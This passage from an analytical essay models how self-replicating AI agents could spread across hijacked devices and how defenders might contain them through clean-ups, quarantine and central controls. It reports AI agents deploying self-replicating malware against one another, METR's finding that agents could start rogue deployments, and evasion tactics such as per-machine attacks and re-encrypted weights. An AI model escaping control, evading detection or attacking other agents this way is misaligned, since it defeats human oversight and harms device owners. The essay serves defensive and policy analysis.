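AI companies already work somewhat like this, since they can run millions of copies of a model without giving any copy the means to install itself elsewhere. But customers want AI agents that can set up servers, move large files and fix broken installations, and those skills are much of what a replicator needs. Accidents are therefore harder to rule out with AI than with Phoenix and Drexler's factories, since a factory can make chairs without being able to gather its own materials in the wild.

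### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Boudry makes essentially the same argument as Kurzweil, with well-behaved AI as the immune system. A common objection is that defenders have to succeed every time, because a replicator has to succeed only once.

This is right about persistence. As with the 10,000 independent breeders, a tiny chance of failure adds up over many attempts, and the AI can persist after a single escape if some of its copies stay hidden.

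A takeover requires much more, because the population has to keep growing while defenders respond. Suppose a replicator repeatedly discovers new security holes. Each discovery lets its numbers grow by a factor $g$ before defenders react, and a share $s$ of the copies survives the clean-up. After $k$ waves the population is

$$N_k = N_0\,(gs)^k.$$

If each wave multiplies the population by ten and 5% of the copies survive the clean-up, the population halves with every wave, and ten waves would reduce 10,000 copies to about ten. If 20% survive, the population doubles with every wave until it runs out of machines. Defenders can therefore fall behind at the start of every wave and still shrink the population over time, provided that they remove more than 90% of the copies each time.

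Adaptation could change the result, because clean-ups leave behind the copies that are hardest to remove, so $s$ may rise. If $s$ started at 5% and rose by a fifth with each wave, it would pass 10% after four waves, and the number of copies would start to grow despite the clean-ups. To prevent this, defenders would have to improve their clean-ups at least as fast as the replicator adapts.

One success could also be enough for a takeover if it stopped defenders from responding later. An AI might corrupt the servers that distribute security updates or delete the backups needed to restore machines. Boudry's exception, an AI that improves itself too quickly for anyone to react, would have the same effect. A single wave might also do catastrophic harm before defenders cleaned it up, even if the population shrank afterwards, so a favourable long-run average isn't sufficient for safety.

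### How quickly defenders have to respond

A population that doubles daily shrinks only if defenders remove more than half of it each day. If it doubles every $T$ days, the share they must remove daily just to hold it level is

$$1 - 2^{-1/T}.$$

| Doubling time | Share to remove each day | Growth during a week's delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 50% | 128-fold |
| 3 days | 21% | 5-fold |
| 1 week | 9% | 2-fold |
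| 30 days | 2% | 1.2-fold |

A delay lengthens the clean-up more when defenders remove copies slowly. Suppose defenders wait a week before acting against a population that doubles daily. If they then remove 75% of the copies each day while the rest keep doubling, the population halves daily, and the delay adds seven days to the clean-up. If they remove only 60% a day, the delay adds about 22 days.

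Delay also gives the replicator more chances to produce a variant that the clean-up can't remove. In the earlier example, one new copy in 10,000 can evade a control, and 30% of those start a lasting lineage. If defenders start removing 75% of copies a day when there are 100, the population makes about 200 more, and the chance that control fails is 0.6%. If they start a week later, the population makes about 38,000 more in all, and the chance is 68%.

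These averages can mislead when defenders can't reach some of the copies. Suppose 9,000 copies are on office computers, which defenders clean completely every day, and 1,000 are on TV boxes that nobody checks. On the first day defenders remove 90% of the copies, far more than they seem to need to. But the copies on TV boxes double daily, and in a little over three days the population is back to 10,000.

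The most careful study of response times, *Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003), simulated an ordinary worm like Code Red. The simulation had 360,000 vulnerable machines, and each infected machine tried ten random addresses a second. The study focused on blocking the worm's traffic because patching was too slow. In the real Code Red outbreak, it took 16 days before most machines were patched, and thousands still weren't after six weeks.

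The study compared two ways of blocking a worm. A blacklist blocks all traffic from machines known to be infected, while a content filter blocks any message that contains the worm's code. If every machine on the internet took part, a blacklist had to react in under 20 minutes to keep infections to 1% for a day, while a content filter had to react within two hours.

The 20-minute limit is the point at which R equals 1. With 360,000 targets among 4.3 billion addresses, an infected machine needs about 20 minutes to find its next victim. If the blacklist takes longer, each copy makes more than one other before the blacklist catches it, and the worm keeps spreading. A filter allows more time because it can use a single description of the worm to block every copy at once.

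Filtering enough of the internet was as hard as reacting fast enough. With a two-hour reaction time, filters around the customers of three quarters of the internet's component networks still let the worm reach over a quarter of the vulnerable machines. Filters at the 40 largest networks kept that share below 5%, because most traffic passes through them. But even the best realistic arrangement, with filters at the 100 largest networks covering 99.7% of the routes between networks, failed against faster worms. A worm ten times as fast as Code Red infected at least 18% of its targets however quickly the filters reacted. Moore and colleagues doubted that anyone could build a system good enough to prevent such epidemics.

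These requirements would be far looser for an AI replicator because it would spread slowly. If installing a model on a household device takes 28 to 51 hours, as Volny reports, then blocking each copy within a day would keep R below 1. People can work at that speed, but companies would have to detect intruders much faster than they do now, which typically takes ten days.

Content filters may be less useful against AI. Moore and colleagues noted that if a worm changes its contents for every victim, a filter has no advantage over a blacklist. Michael Bailey, a co-author of the Mirai study, told Engadget that an AI botnet would need to retrain its own models to change its signature and behaviour in this way, which Anthropic didn't attempt. Retraining seems unnecessary, because an agent can write a different attack for each machine without it, as the Toronto worm did, and encrypting the weights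 with a new key each time would make every transfer look different.

### Whether speed gives a replicator away

Freitas's point about heat has a rough counterpart on computer networks. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic sees a trade-off between stealth and speed, which helps defenders. An AI worm would have to send files of several gigabytes to each new device, and splitting a model across several devices would cause unusual traffic between them.

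If the files total 5 gigabytes, a copy that sends them once a day uploads about half a megabit a second on average, which few people would notice. Sending them once an hour takes about 11 megabits a second, enough to slow down many home connections. It's normal for a TV box to download gigabytes, because people watch films on it, but uploading gigabytes all day is suspicious.

Unlike heat, this traffic isn't fixed by the laws of physics. Developers keep finding ways to fit the same ability into a smaller model, and a new copy could download its weights from a public website, as some agents did in Palisade's tests. The website could refuse suspicious requests, but it would have to tell them apart from ordinary users' requests.

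A replicator could also avoid moving its weights. TechRadar describes Anthropic's concern about AI that steals people's login details and uses them to run on commercial AI services. Such a replicator would create little network traffic, but the companies that run those services could cut it off. Replicators that are hard to detect this way may therefore be easier to stop in other ways.

### Whether AI helps defenders more than attackers

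In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find security holes in important software and write working attacks on them without expert help. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the model could find more than ten thousand such holes. At first Anthropic gave it only to a limited number of companies.

In *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026) expects AI to help defence more than attack "eventually, probably". He bases this on how easily people can confirm and fix a weakness. Phones, web browsers and large internet services are easy to update, so a defender who finds a weakness can soon fix it nearly everywhere. Fridges, cars and industrial equipment may have weaknesses that are just as easy to find but that nobody can fix. In large systems of thousands of interacting services,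 it may be hard to tell whether a suspected weakness is real. Schneier thinks there could be a few years of constant hacks before defence gains the advantage.

Browsers are an encouraging example. Live in the Future reports that an AI system at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found 271 unknown vulnerabilities in a single run. We can't tell from that count how many of them attackers would have found or could have used. But Firefox normally updates itself, so most users get each repair without doing anything.

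Defenders also have an advantage if they get the best models first, because they can search their software for holes before attackers have models capable of finding them. This advantage lasts only until criminals obtain a comparable model, and The Decoder expects open-weight models to catch up soon. It also reports that Palisade's researchers consider the future balance between attack and defence an open question and expect AI to do most of the work on both sides.

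Patches alone can't stop a replicator if too many devices never receive them. If a share $v$ of the vulnerable devices never updates, patching all the others reduces R to $vR$. If that share is a quarter, patches would stop a replicator with an R of 3 but not one with an R of 5. Even if owners replaced a fifth of the remaining unpatched devices with secure ones each year, it would still take about three years to get rid of half of them.

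AI makes this worse in one respect, because attackers can now search for weaknesses in obscure devices that were never worth a human expert's time. Bailey told Engadget that AI would change "the economics between attackers and defenders" rather than do anything new. That may well be true of each individual attack, but attacks that take less effort can make previously ignored devices usable, which raises the carrying capacity.

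### Protecting devices that nobody patches

Defenders can sometimes stop a replicator from using a device without repairing the device. Schneier recommends putting fridges, thermostats and industrial controllers behind a regularly updated firewall so that strangers on the internet can't reach them.

Internet providers can also isolate customers whose devices are infected. *Internet Quarantines* (Schneier, 2010) discusses a proposal by Microsoft's Scott Charney that providers quarantine infected computers and clean them before letting them back online. Engadget reports that providers used a version of this very effectively against Mirai. They told customers about the infection and limited their access to a short list of safe websites. Anthropic now suggests doing the same against AI worms.

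Quarantine addresses the problem of the unchecked TV box, since the provider can act even if the owner has forgotten the box exists. But the provider has to recognise the infection first, and false alarms would cut uninfected customers off from most of the internet. A replicator that copied itself rarely might persist because it didn't look suspicious enough for providers to act, but it would also grow more slowly.

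Anthropic also cites the United Kingdom's ban on easily guessable default passwords for internet-connected devices. The ban applies to new products, so it reduces the supply of vulnerable devices but doesn't make the old ones safe.

Bailey thinks ordinary security measures like these are the right response. He told Engadget that "even misbehaving agents" will struggle against hardened devices. In Geo News (2026), Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, calls Anthropic's warning an interesting technical paper "with more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". Jessica Ji of Georgetown University says in the same article that nobody yet knows how likely AI is to spread by itself. Better passwords and the other measures would be worth having even if the warning proved wrong, because botnets run by people exploit the same devices.

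Anthropic's researchers don't expect these measures to eliminate replicators. According to Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*, they recommend making it hard for replicators to spread and preparing for a world in which replicators "are here to stay". Boudry is far less worried but similarly predicts that replicators will persist.

AI that hunts feral AI could cause trouble too, as Joy feared of active shields. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes an experiment in which Anthropic asked three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite a shared program in another programming language. Their goals conflicted, and agents used self-replicating malware against one another. Anthropic designed the experiment to resemble behaviour it had already seen in real use. The experiment is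 only indirect evidence about AI defenders, because the agents weren't hunting replicators. But two companies' defensive agents might similarly treat each other as intruders.

However, defensive AI doesn't have to replicate. An agent that watches a provider's traffic or searches a company's own code for security holes can stay on one computer. This follows Phoenix and Drexler's advice, since it doesn't release anything that could spread. But such an agent can't clean a machine without the owner's permission, so quarantine would still be necessary.

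### Control over reproduction

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want to prevent the problem earlier by keeping the reproduction of evolvable AI under complete, centralised human control. They think control must be complete because imperfect control undermines itself.

AI agents are easiest to control inside an AI company, which owns the computers and can inspect everything on them, but even there control is incomplete. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whether AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without people's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust against security measures and monitoring. It expected the robustness that agents could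 plausibly achieve to increase substantially within months.

METR had unusually good access for an outside group, including the companies' most capable internal models and records of the models' reasoning. But the companies could redact private information about themselves, and any of them could have withdrawn without the public knowing. METR still stands by its conclusions. Those conclusions concern machines that a company can switch off. Shutting down copies on hijacked devices around the world would presumably be harder.

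Even imperfect central control can greatly delay the point at which a replicator establishes itself. Suppose people release ten replicators a year, each from a single copy with an R of 1.5, so that each has a two-thirds chance of dying out. The probability that none of the ten establishes itself is about 2%. If controls prevent nine of the ten releases, that probability rises to 67% for one year, but falls to about 2% over ten years. Controls of this quality would therefore make a replicator take about ten times as long to establish itself, but wouldn't prevent it from doing so. The delay would be valuable if defenders used it to replace insecure devices.

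Rana and Singh turn the idea of central control into something that regulators could check. Their proposed assessment covers five properties of an AI system:

- whether it can start new copies of itself
- whether its prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one copy to the next
- whether it can change them, for example by rewriting or retraining
- what rewards some variants over others, such as profit or evading detection
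- what it can reach, such as web browsers, cloud computers or robots

One proposal would require developers of high-impact agents to record each system's ancestry, including the prompts, memories and model versions it came from. Defenders could then see whether a harmful trait was spreading through a family of agents, and when they found one bad variant, they could look up its relatives.

Rana and Singh propose that, to be released, an agent must not obtain cloud computers or deploy itself without supervision. Each variant would carry a digital signature that the developer could revoke, and the developer would have to test in advance that the agent still accepts being shut down in unfamiliar situations. Most of these rules are pass-or-fail, so auditors could apply them without agreeing on how dangerous evolution is. But the rule on cloud computers would limit agents' ability to rent and set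 up servers, which is useful work.

Signatures work only on machines that check them. A cloud company could refuse to run an agent whose signature the developer had revoked, which would help keep replicators out of data centres, but a hijacked TV box would run the agent anyway.

Open-weight models are the hardest case for all these proposals. A developer can't revoke weights that thousands of people have downloaded, and anyone can alter them without recording the change. Chris Canal, head of the AI-testing company EquiStamp, told Engadget that nobody has found a robust way to prevent an open-weight model from acting as a worm. In work with the research group FAR.AI, his company found that "basically any strategy you Google for removing safeguards from a model works".

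Developers could test a model before publishing its weights and keep the weights private if it can replicate. They would also have to test modified versions, since a model that refuses to replicate or makes mistakes during installation may do better after a little retraining. Countries would need to agree on this policy, because a single developer who published a capable model would undo the restraint of the others. Withholding weights would also hurt defenders who use open models to find holes in their own software.

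It is too late to restrict access to some models. Anyone can download GLM-5.2, the model that completed Anthropic's simplified replication test, so defenders have to rely on making devices harder to break into and infected ones easier to isolate.
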